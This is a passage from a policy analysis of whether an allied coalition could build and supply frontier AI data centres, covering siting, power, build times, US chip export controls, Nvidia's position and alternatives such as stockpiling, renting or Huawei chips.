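Leicht allows much less for energy, with 3 billion dollars for electricity and 10 billion for generation and grid improvements. AI data centres draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. A fleet with 7 GW of facility power, running at 70 per cent, would use 43 terawatt-hours a year. That would cost 3.2 billion dollars at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. Leicht's electricity budget therefore covers about one year of full operation, which would be enough only if most of the fleet started late in the four years.

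### Where a coalition could build

Costs differ little between the possible hosts, because chips cost much the same everywhere, so speed matters more. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100 MW American data centre, roughly 10 billion dollars, by 543 million, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by 441 million. Most of the loss from delay is income from customers, whereas Leicht's project would mainly lose research time in its early years.

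Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie estimate that a data centre takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most other countries take two to three years. Each estimate is an average across grid-connected sites and sites that start on their own gas turbines. The estimates run from the point when a developer has its main permits and a confirmed source of power. After first operation, a site needs about another year to reach full capacity. A German site approved on the project's first day would reach full capacity after about 54 months, six months beyond Leicht's four years. The researchers have only moderate to low confidence in their figures for countries other than the United States.

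| Possible host | Main attraction | Months to first operation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | Wind, hydropower, cool climate | 24 to 36 (Finland) | Danish and Finnish grids already face too many requests |
| France | Nuclear power, prepared sites | 24 to 36 | Little large-scale AI capacity so far |
| Iberia | Solar and other renewable power | No estimate | Largest tracked site has 33 MW |
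| Canada | Hydropower | 24 to 36 | Turbine shortages for planned gas power |
| Australia | Solar power and land | 24 to 36 | Largest tracked site has 41 MW |
| Germany | Former industrial zones with large power supplies | 42 | One of Europe's most congested grids |
| Britain | Priority zones for AI data centres | 34 | Long grid queues outside Scotland |
| Gulf (UAE) | State control of utilities | 22 | War and dependence on a government outside the coalition |

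The Nordic countries look like the obvious choice, but other developers are drawn by the same advantages. Finland lets developers seek several permits at once, and its large wind farms often produce more power than it needs. Finland and Canada come directly after the Emirates and the United States in the Carnegie ranking by lifetime value. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports the IEA's finding in November 2026 that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed the peak demand that local grids can support. The agency does not expect all of them to go ahead.

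Some of those plans are not real projects, because developers often file speculative or duplicate requests. People in the industry told the Carnegie researchers that two-thirds of data-centre power requests are dropped when the applicants have to pay. A determined government could also move the project to the front of the queue, but it could not build the missing power lines as easily. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), transmission work can take three to five times as long as building a large data centre.

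Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. The IET, an engineering institution, reports that 140 proposed data centre schemes there could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. The government hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut the wait for a grid connection by up to five years, so a site inside one might be connected much sooner than the national average.

France has perhaps the best starting position. It has identified twelve sites with land permits in place, and four more near power stations where it promises an almost immediate connection. Leicht also suggests German industrial areas where the factories have closed but the power supply remains. In both cases the project would use an existing power connection, which could save more time than cheap electricity or generous tax terms.

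The project might also get connected sooner if it agreed to use less power at busy times, because grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks. The IEA calculates that if data centres could cut their grid demand for 1 per cent of the time, the United States and the European Union could connect about 110 GW more of them. The project could do this more easily than a company serving millions of customers, because a laboratory that used most of its chips for research could save its work, pause a training run and resume it later.

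Leicht adds South Korea and Japan to these hosts, and he would spread the work among countries that can build quickly and countries with room for very large sites. He treats his colleagues' report as the playbook, but they wrote it for a coalition that the United States would lead, and they consider American technology and capital indispensable. Their timelines assume an experienced operator that can get chips when it wants them.

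### Spreading one training run over several sites

Spreading the fleet over many countries makes power easier to find but training harder to organise. During initial training, the chips repeatedly combine the small adjustments each has calculated for the model's weights. Links between distant sites carry less data and take longer than cables inside a building, so expensive chips may stand idle while they wait. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks greater capacity at a single site helps in training more capable models.

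Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, and cites Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. Training across campuses within one region is much easier than training across sites in Finland, Canada and Australia.

Most frontier runs do not need a very large site. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, the earlier example's 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 chips needs about 190 MW of IT power, which one medium-sized site could supply. A run on 400,000 chips would need about 740 MW. In 2025 Epoch AI thought the largest run in late 2027 might use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s if past trends held. That would take about 2 GW, more than any single site has today. Kaplan's figures on the modest size of recent Claude runs make a run that large look less likely.

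A coalition would therefore want at least one site of several hundred megawatts, with room to reach a gigawatt. Smaller sites could run experiments, research agents and inference, which are easy to split between sites. They could also do much of the reinforcement learning, since chips in many places can generate attempts at a problem and send the results to the site that updates the model. This division makes engineering sense but is politically difficult, because every government that contributes funding will want investment at home and only one or two countries can have the main site.

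### Local opposition and physical security

Data centres have become unpopular in the United States, even in states that used to welcome them. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Opponents worry about electricity bills, pollution and the loss of jobs to AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA's analysis does not yet show a clear link between data-centre growth and electricity prices. A site that uses spare grid capacity and pays its share can lower other customers' bills, but if a utility builds new lines for the site and spreads the cost over everyone, their bills rise.

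Leicht plans for this kind of trouble with payments to host regions and promises to protect households from higher prices. These measures address complaints about bills, but they would do less for people who object to gas turbines next door or to AI itself. Google is building a gas plant to power a Texas data centre, and the plant could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. A coalition that turned to gas for speed would have to defend similar plants to voters in places with stricter climate targets. Spreading the sites out means that no region carries the whole burden, but it also gives opponents more places to stop part of the project.

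In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf then rose nineteenfold, to 5 million dollars for 100 million of cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a prolonged war would turn the Emirates' 3.5 per cent advantage over the United States in lifetime value into a deficit of 7.8 per cent. Relying on the Gulf would also let another government cut off the project's compute, when the project is meant to free its members from foreign pressure.

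Keeping the sites secret offers little protection. Large AI sites need so much cooling equipment that Epoch AI finds and measures them from satellite images, and a hostile army can do the same. Using several sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but each needs its own guards, air defence and protection against theft of the model's weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) suggests deciding separately which hardware and which kinds of work belong in which country. The coalition could keep its most valuable weights at a few well-defended sites and use the other sites for less sensitive work.

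### The comparison with Germany's gas terminals

Leicht answers doubts about speed with the example of Germany, a country known for slow construction and local objections, which built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. The German parliament passed a special law to speed up approvals. The example does show that a rich democracy can shorten its own procedures when it feels threatened enough, and a coalition that felt equally threatened could do the same for data centres and power lines.

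The comparison does not hold for equipment. Germany's first terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, was a chartered ship that already existed and could turn liquefied gas back into gas at the quayside. The Germans had to build a jetty and a pipeline to it. Nobody can charter a gigawatt data centre, and its transformers and turbines come from factories with full order books, so a law in Berlin or Brussels would not make them arrive sooner. A data centre also takes a large amount of energy out of the national system, whereas a gas terminal adds to it.

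The nearest equivalent to the German ship is mobile gas generators. xAI used them to start its first Colossus site quickly, and ran turbines there before it had formal air permits. A coalition might do the same for a few hundred megawatts if it could find the generators. Where a strong grid connection already exists, emergency permits could allow a first hall to start operating in perhaps 13 to 18 months, as at the fastest American sites. The full fleet would take 24 to 34 months to start operating and another year to reach full power, or 36 to 46 months in total. To finish within four years, the coalition would have to approve every site and secure its power within the first year, and in the slower countries within the first two months.

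During the wait, Leicht would take over government supercomputers and rent whatever chips he could find, at a cost of about 25 billion dollars. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceXAI, that sum would rent about 325,000 chips for 20 months, if that many were available.

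## Whether the United States would sell the chips

The coalition would need American consent whether it rented chips or bought them. Nvidia and its main competitors are American, and American export law applies to their chips wherever they are made. As of December 2026, that law lets France, Canada and Japan buy as many as they can afford. It is less clear whether Washington would keep allowing this once an ally had a laboratory that could take business from Anthropic or OpenAI.

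### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to list sensitive goods and technology and require a licence before anyone exports them from the United States, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. BIS can also act quickly, because the law exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft and wait for comments. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which reopened some chip sales to China, therefore took effect on the day BIS published it.

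BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a score, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the score stays about the same whichever number format the chip uses. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion and scores 36,000. The strictest category of control starts at 4,800, though it also includes some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon. Every chip a frontier project would want scores far above 4,800.

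TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a French buyer could receive them without their entering the United States. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment that every advanced chip factory uses. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide version of the rule for AI chips in November 2026, and that the rule still applies to a chip after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

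The rule also applies to European companies. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for shipping foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

When a sale needs a licence, the seller applies for it. BIS and other agencies judge the application under one of three policies: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or a case-by-case review with no presumption. BIS estimates that the standard form takes 29.7 minutes to submit, but Nvidia said the review of its applications for China took more than half a year (Freedom Bunker, *Revealed*, 2026).

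### What an ally needs today

Under current US rules, France, Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, Australia and South Korea need no licence even for a million chips. The rules are based on destination and use, and set no limit on quantity for these countries.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists the destinations that require a licence: countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns for the United States, countries under an American arms embargo, the United Arab Emirates and, since November, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45. If the coalition built in the Emirates for speed, its supplier would have to apply for a licence unless the recipient and all the users were on a list of approved organisations. The application would carry a presumption of approval.

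Wherever a data centre is, its supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. It equals only 333 B200s. The supplier has to ask who owns the data centre's customers, and if the data centre will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

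A laboratory that served only its member governments would pass this test easily, but it might have more trouble if it tried to earn money in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A coalition that ran on American chips could therefore lose access to a large market, whatever its own policy towards China.

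The freedom to buy is also only a default, which BIS can withdraw. Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can add countries to the five new ones after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS could write a new rule that took effect immediately. It might also send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter like the one that took Fable offline in June, though it would need grounds that applied to a friendly country. The legal doubts about the June letter would hardly apply to one about chips, because chips are physical goods that cross a border.

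American law would also still apply to the chips after delivery. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the data centre's operator had no part in importing the hardware. BIS aimed this at Chinese tenants. It could write a similar rule about training frontier models in Europe, but it would then have to enforce that rule against a government on that government's own soil, so threatening to withhold later deliveries would be more credible.

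### Two years of changing rules

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes its three tiers of countries. Nearly twenty close allies could buy more or less freely, about 25 embargoed countries could buy almost nothing, and everyone else could buy up to a limit. The rule also introduced the first export control on the weights of AI models.

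France, Canada and Japan were in the favoured tier, but most European Union members were not. The European Commission objected that the rule gave countries "second-tier status" and said EU members should be able to buy without limits, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the United States had used the rule to tell 120 nations they could not count on American AI. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

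The new administration preferred to deal with countries one at a time. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Each allowance was just over 1 per cent of the fleet Leicht proposes.

The Emirates got better terms in July 2026, when BIS moved them into a group of favoured destinations and let their government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion. The Emirates also reaffirmed a commitment to match their investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure.

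The January 2026 rule on China shows what conditions the United States sets on chip sales to a rival. It covers chips that score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but not the newer Blackwell chips. BIS now reviews applications to export the older chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The seller must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, that chip factories will not divert capacity from American orders, and that shipments to China will not exceed half of the product's American sales. A laboratory in the United States must test every shipment.

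President Trump announced the policy in December 2025 on the condition that the American government would receive 25 per cent. A 25 per cent tariff followed. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it applies to a narrow group of advanced AI chips and exempts those that support the domestic supply chain. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can collect the tariff when they arrive.

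Close allies came nearest to losing their free access in early 2026. On 26 February a draft rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" went to other agencies for comment. According to *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026), the rule might have made exports of 200,000 chips or more conditional on investment in American data centres or on security guarantees, even for close allies. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the administration was probably divided. Leicht's order is fifteen times that threshold, so it would have required negotiation from the start under the draft.

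The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 dealt mainly with Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an IFP estimate that such rentals supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, and smuggling another 22 per cent. Data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or drop those customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, and a day later a Dubai operator with a Chinese client gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal in Malaysia.

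The November rule also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its tiers and its control on model weights. BIS described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. An ally seeking a firm assurance about chips from Washington would have to decide which of these agencies could give one.

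On the same day, Commerce named 33 consortia that will sell American AI abroad with federal support. The scheme, originally the American AI Exports Program, is now the American SI Exports Program because the administration has adopted the term "super intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that 19 companies lead the consortia and that Commerce had received 78 applications. Each consortium offers a full package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists possible benefits, including priority in licence reviews and referrals for federal financing.

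The programme's rules favour selling allies American models along with the chips. Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model in each package, as Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains. A maximalist project needs the chips but not the model. Since 30 November, however, companies have been able to apply with a specific foreign deal and supply only the parts that the buyer needs. In principle, an American consortium could ask for federal help to sell a European laboratory only chips and servers.

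### The licences for China

On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the licences to export chips to China. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them by 11 May. Tencent was to receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, although HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that three of them were added only after the approvals. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, said two other companies in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smuggling.

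Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none of the chips had reached a customer by May. It also reports that the head of BIS told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. China blocked the imports at first, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. If every approved chip had arrived, the Chinese buyers would have gained roughly an eighth of the computing power in Leicht's plan.

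An administration that approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese companies evidently does not object to foreign AI development as such. It wanted the money and saw chips as something to trade. In July 2025 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the controls on Nvidia a "negotiating chip", as RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025) reports. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) observes that the government increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy and less as a response to security concerns. Some former officials worry about negotiating national security decisions in exchange for trade concessions or government revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

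The China licences are good evidence that Washington would sell chips to an ally with modest aims, but much weaker evidence that it would supply a serious competitor. The approved chips were a generation old, and the conditions put American customers first. BIS also refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics. Washington was selling on terms that it expected to keep the buyers behind. A project that aimed to match the frontier would want current chips, in numbers close to what the leaders have.

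### Nvidia's interest in selling

Nvidia gains from every additional buyer, including one that competes with American AI laboratories. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the company took a charge of 4.5 billion dollars in one quarter. By July the government had assured Nvidia that it could sell the chip again. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that month that every civilian AI model should "run best on the U.S. technology stack", wherever it is built. By that reasoning, a European frontier model trained on Nvidia chips would be an American success.

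Nvidia has had unusual access to the people who write the rules. In January 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting the terms for the H200 that he and Huang had met Trump, and that the president "wants this to go fast". Freedom Bunker also reports that a Commerce investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, stalled after Teter contacted the agents in charge.

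Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence services had reportedly concluded that the executive passed information to Beijing, which China denies. According to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Nvidia's board accepted the resignation unanimously and its chairman said it did not intend to take Huang back. Trump then publicly urged Nvidia to reinstate him, and the board did so on 23 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct and no risk to national security. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls.

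The affair suggests that Huang's standing with the president can survive a lot. It also gave Congress a reason to watch Nvidia's exports closely, and the committee planned to interview Huang and Teter behind closed doors at the start of December. The rule against Chinese rentals came out four days after he resigned. The timing may be a coincidence, because lawyers had long been waiting for the rule.

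Nvidia would probably argue for a sale to a coalition, but how strongly would depend on the market. It would have good reason to lobby for a customer that wanted 3 million chips if supply were plentiful, but it would lose little from a blocked sale if American companies would buy the same chips at the same price. Even then, it might prefer to have the coalition as a customer, because some of its largest American buyers now design their own chips. Nvidia would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of upsetting the laboratories that buy or rent most of what it makes.

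### How American motives would change if the project succeeded

The chip rules of 2025 and 2026 were aimed at China, at countries from which chips are diverted to China, or at bringing investment to the United States. None singled out an ally for building a rival model. That is little reassurance, because no ally has tried to build one on anything like this scale, so Washington has not had to decide how to respond. The best available approach is to examine American officials' reasons for selling or refusing, and how each would change if the project started to work.

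| Consideration | While the project looks weak | As it nears the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from chips | Favours selling | Favours selling, if chips are plentiful |
| Allied dependence | Favours selling | Divided: the ally still needs chips but stops needing American models |
| Disbelief in the project | Favours selling | Gone |
| Scarce chips | Favours refusal if Americans are waiting | Much the same, but orders are larger |
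| Spread of dangerous capability | Matters little | Favours refusal |
| Competition with American laboratories | Matters little | Favours refusal |

About $190 to $240 billion of Leicht's budget would go on chips and related equipment, much of it to Nvidia. But this is a gain for the United States only if nobody else would have bought the chips, and Anthropic, for one, has been short of them.

A chip shortage could stop a sale even without hostility towards the project. The conditions in the China rule suggest how this might happen if BIS applied them to allies. The coalition would buy about 750,000 chips a year, which would probably fit within the limit of half of American sales. The requirement that exports not make any American customer wait longer would be much harder to meet, because almost any export delays somebody when there is a queue.

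American companies struggle to find places at home to build data centres, and Mint suggests that they may take over the capacity in South-East Asia that Chinese tenants have to leave. If chips pile up for lack of American electricity, Washington has less reason to keep them at home, but it may still prefer that they go to foreign data centres that serve American companies. The November rule already favours American companies, because those with headquarters in the United States can bring chips into the five newly controlled countries without a licence if their suppliers report the shipments.

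American officials and companies differ on how they want allies to depend on the United States. Huang would be content for allies to depend on American chips. Mast's AI Overwatch Act, a bill that his committee advanced in January 2026, would go further and encourage allies to rely mainly on American AI systems, as w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026) reports. A successful project would still satisfy Huang, who would go on selling it new chips every year, but it would defeat the bill's purpose.

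Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Americans would have two objections to a fast follower that releases its models openly. If it stayed four months behind, he said, Americans would have four months to prepare their defences before every terrorist and rogue state had the same capability. American companies worth a trillion dollars would also have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. He doubted that anyone could persuade Washington that this was a good idea.

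His argument about terrorists applies less to a maximalist project that kept its weights secret, though Washington would have to trust the coalition's security. Some Americans would not trust any foreign site. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces this view to a memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI to become a main instrument of strategic competition within a few years and wanted the essential data centres kept in the United States. His concern was mostly with places like the Gulf states, and Canada or France could offer far better guarantees. Secrecy would not answer the commercial objection, because a closed European model as good as Claude would compete with Claude for every government contract in Europe.

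American doubt that the project will succeed may be the coalition's best protection in the early years. If American officials expect it to fail, they can let it spend 200 billion dollars on American hardware and welcome the revenue. This protection lasts only while the project does badly, because a model that came close to the frontier would quickly remove it and raise both security and commercial objections.

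The timing makes this worse. Because the data centres take so long to build, most of the chips would arrive in the second half of the four years, when the laboratory would already have results to show from rented and early hardware. If Washington stopped sales when a quarter of the fleet was in place, the project would fall roughly half a year further behind than planned, and the gap would widen as the American fleets grew. The coalition could order everything early and store the chips, but they would lose much of their value before there was electricity to run them.

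A project that began in 2027 would also need the goodwill of two administrations, because Trump's term ends in January 2029, about halfway through the project. Within four months of the last change of president, a worldwide licensing system had become a rule that nobody enforced. The next administration might likewise disregard a promise made by the present one.

At least at first, the United States is more likely to attach conditions to chip sales than to refuse them outright, since this administration has tended to ask for something in return. It asked for a 25 per cent share on sales to China and matching investment from the Emirates, and it considered asking allies for investment or security guarantees. If "matching" meant a dollar invested in America for every dollar invested at home, the coalition would have to find another 275 to 300 billion dollars, which would raise Leicht's budget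 by more than half. The coalition would own assets that earn rent, such as data centres in Texas, but they would be under American jurisdiction.

Some American conditions would be worth accepting, such as inspections against smuggling or strict rules for guarding the weights, because the coalition would still have what it wanted. But if Washington demanded a say over which models the laboratory trained or whom it served, the coalition would have spent half a trillion dollars and still be dependent. Delay could also do serious damage. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his interview, gives his estimate that the project's cost rises by about 100 billion dollars for every six months of delay. If a delay midway through the project were as expensive as one at the start, a review as slow as the one for the H200 would add about that much.

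The United States might also be able to weaken the coalition without refusing it anything. Leicht expects that Britain, Japan and South Korea may prefer bilateral deals with the United States to joining the project. The United States would give up little by promising those three countries chips and models early, and Canada and the European Union would then have to pay for the project by themselves.

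## What a country could do if the chips were refused

If the United States blocked chip sales, a coalition could use chips it had stored, rent them abroad, buy Chinese ones or design its own. It could also threaten to withhold something American industry needs until sales resumed. Leicht relies mainly on such a threat and expects the project to collapse under American pressure without it. The table compares the first four options.

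| Substitute | Performance | Volume | Time to delivery | Exposure to American law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Nvidia chips | The best available when bought | Perhaps a year's supply | None | Low if they arrived lawfully |
| Rented Nvidia chips | Current | Whatever other customers leave | Short if an operator has free capacity | High, because operators need Nvidia |
| Huawei Ascend | About half an H100 | 1.5 million in 2026, nearly all for China | About eight months to manufacture | High, even for use outside the United States |
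| Own design | At best about an H100 so far | Small | Several years for a new design | High, through factories and design software |

### Stockpiling and renting

Stockpiling chips before a refusal would give the project its preferred hardware. Leicht's plan needs about 750,000 chips a year. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, so a year's reserve would cost $30 billion, not counting servers and cables. Buying the whole fleet at once is much less realistic. The order would take about 30 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and its size might provoke the refusal that the coalition feared.

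Stockpiled chips also become outdated quickly. Nvidia claims that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt. A laboratory relying on old chips would get far less research out of each data centre than its American rivals.

China has already tried stockpiling memory. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Chinese factories are not ready to replace it, and their own high-bandwidth memory will go into only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes this year. The reserve gave China about two years, and a coalition that stockpiled would need a plan for when its own reserve ran out.

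A country could rent current chips instead of buying them, and for a long time renting seemed to be outside American control. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale points out that the November 2026 rule on Chinese tenants departs from that advice, though a European laboratory could still rent Nvidia chips in Norway or Malaysia.

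But the Chinese experience suggests that renting would not protect the project for long if Washington turned against it. Mint reports that some South-East Asian operators had foreseen the rule and had written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American controls changed. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with about $2.5 billion of hardware, probably now needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance. It wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027. An operator that needs Nvidia's next chips has little reason to risk an American blacklist to keep one customer.

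Governments have given way too. Malaysia's second finance minister promised to comply with the new curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimated that, at worst, they would cut the country's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times next year.

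The Ascend is cheaper, at an assumed $20,000, but it provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300. The better of its two versions matches the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters for much of the work of running a finished model. That comparison may already be out of date, because The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei has raised the price of this version by 60 per cent.

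Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its next system joins 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's standard racks. This works only if the software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips to run its models, but it still trains them largely on Nvidia's. In its early years, a maximalist project would need most of its chips for research and training, which Ascend chips do worst.

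Huawei also has few chips to sell. Its entire 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At that rate, the coalition would need Huawei's entire output for almost eight years to assemble Leicht's fleet. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not even satisfy Chinese demand and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Tom's Hardware also reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes around eight months from the first step on the wafer to the finished product, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC.

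Buying the chips would carry a legal risk even if Huawei had plenty. In May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere that using advanced Chinese chips "risks violating U.S. export controls". The reasoning in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) goes like this:

1. Chinese designers probably used American software, or their factories used equipment derived from American technology.
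2. Sending the design to the factory, or the finished chip back to the designer, therefore probably required an American licence.
3. If nobody obtained that licence, the chip is the product of a violation.
4. Anyone who knowingly buys, uses, stores, finances or services such a chip commits a further violation.

The penalties include fines, prison and loss of the right to receive American exports. BIS allows people to obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

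BIS first used stronger wording. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated the controls. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the law firm Crowell & Moring says it thinks the softer text amounts to much the same thing, because it reads the guidance as a prohibition on non-Americans too, with no standard licence exception available. BIS named the older Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples. The Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 TPP, well above the control threshold, so the same presumption would apply to it.

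No government has openly defied the warning. Malaysia came closest in September 2026, when it considered the 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. It had signed nothing, but a purchase would have made it the first foreign government to publicly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Two months later Malaysia promised to comply with the new rules on Nvidia chips, which makes it less likely to defy the warning about Huawei's. A European government would also object that buying from Huawei would replace dependence on an unreliable ally with dependence on a rival.

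### A chip of the coalition's own

Several companies in allied countries design AI processors or chips for supercomputers, including Rebellions and FuriosaAI in South Korea and SiPearl in France. Rebellions presented a chip in 2025 with roughly the peak speed of an H100. All of these companies produce far fewer chips than Huawei. Google has shown that a buyer of Nvidia's chips can develop a serious alternative, but it has used its own chips since 2015 and had an enormous business to run on them.

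A chip designed in Europe would still have to be made by a foreign company, TSMC or Samsung, and would need foreign memory. The EU's most advanced chip factory, in Ireland, belongs to Intel, an American company. The designers would probably use American software, so the foreign direct product rule could apply to the finished chip even if no American company sold it.

BIS can already refuse fabrication. Holland & Knight explain that a chip factory anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers based in Taiwan and in two groups of mostly allied countries can qualify as authorised, but Israeli designers cannot and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A French company could have its chip made today, but only because BIS's current rules allow it. The November measures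 bar Chinese designers from using TSMC and Samsung, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

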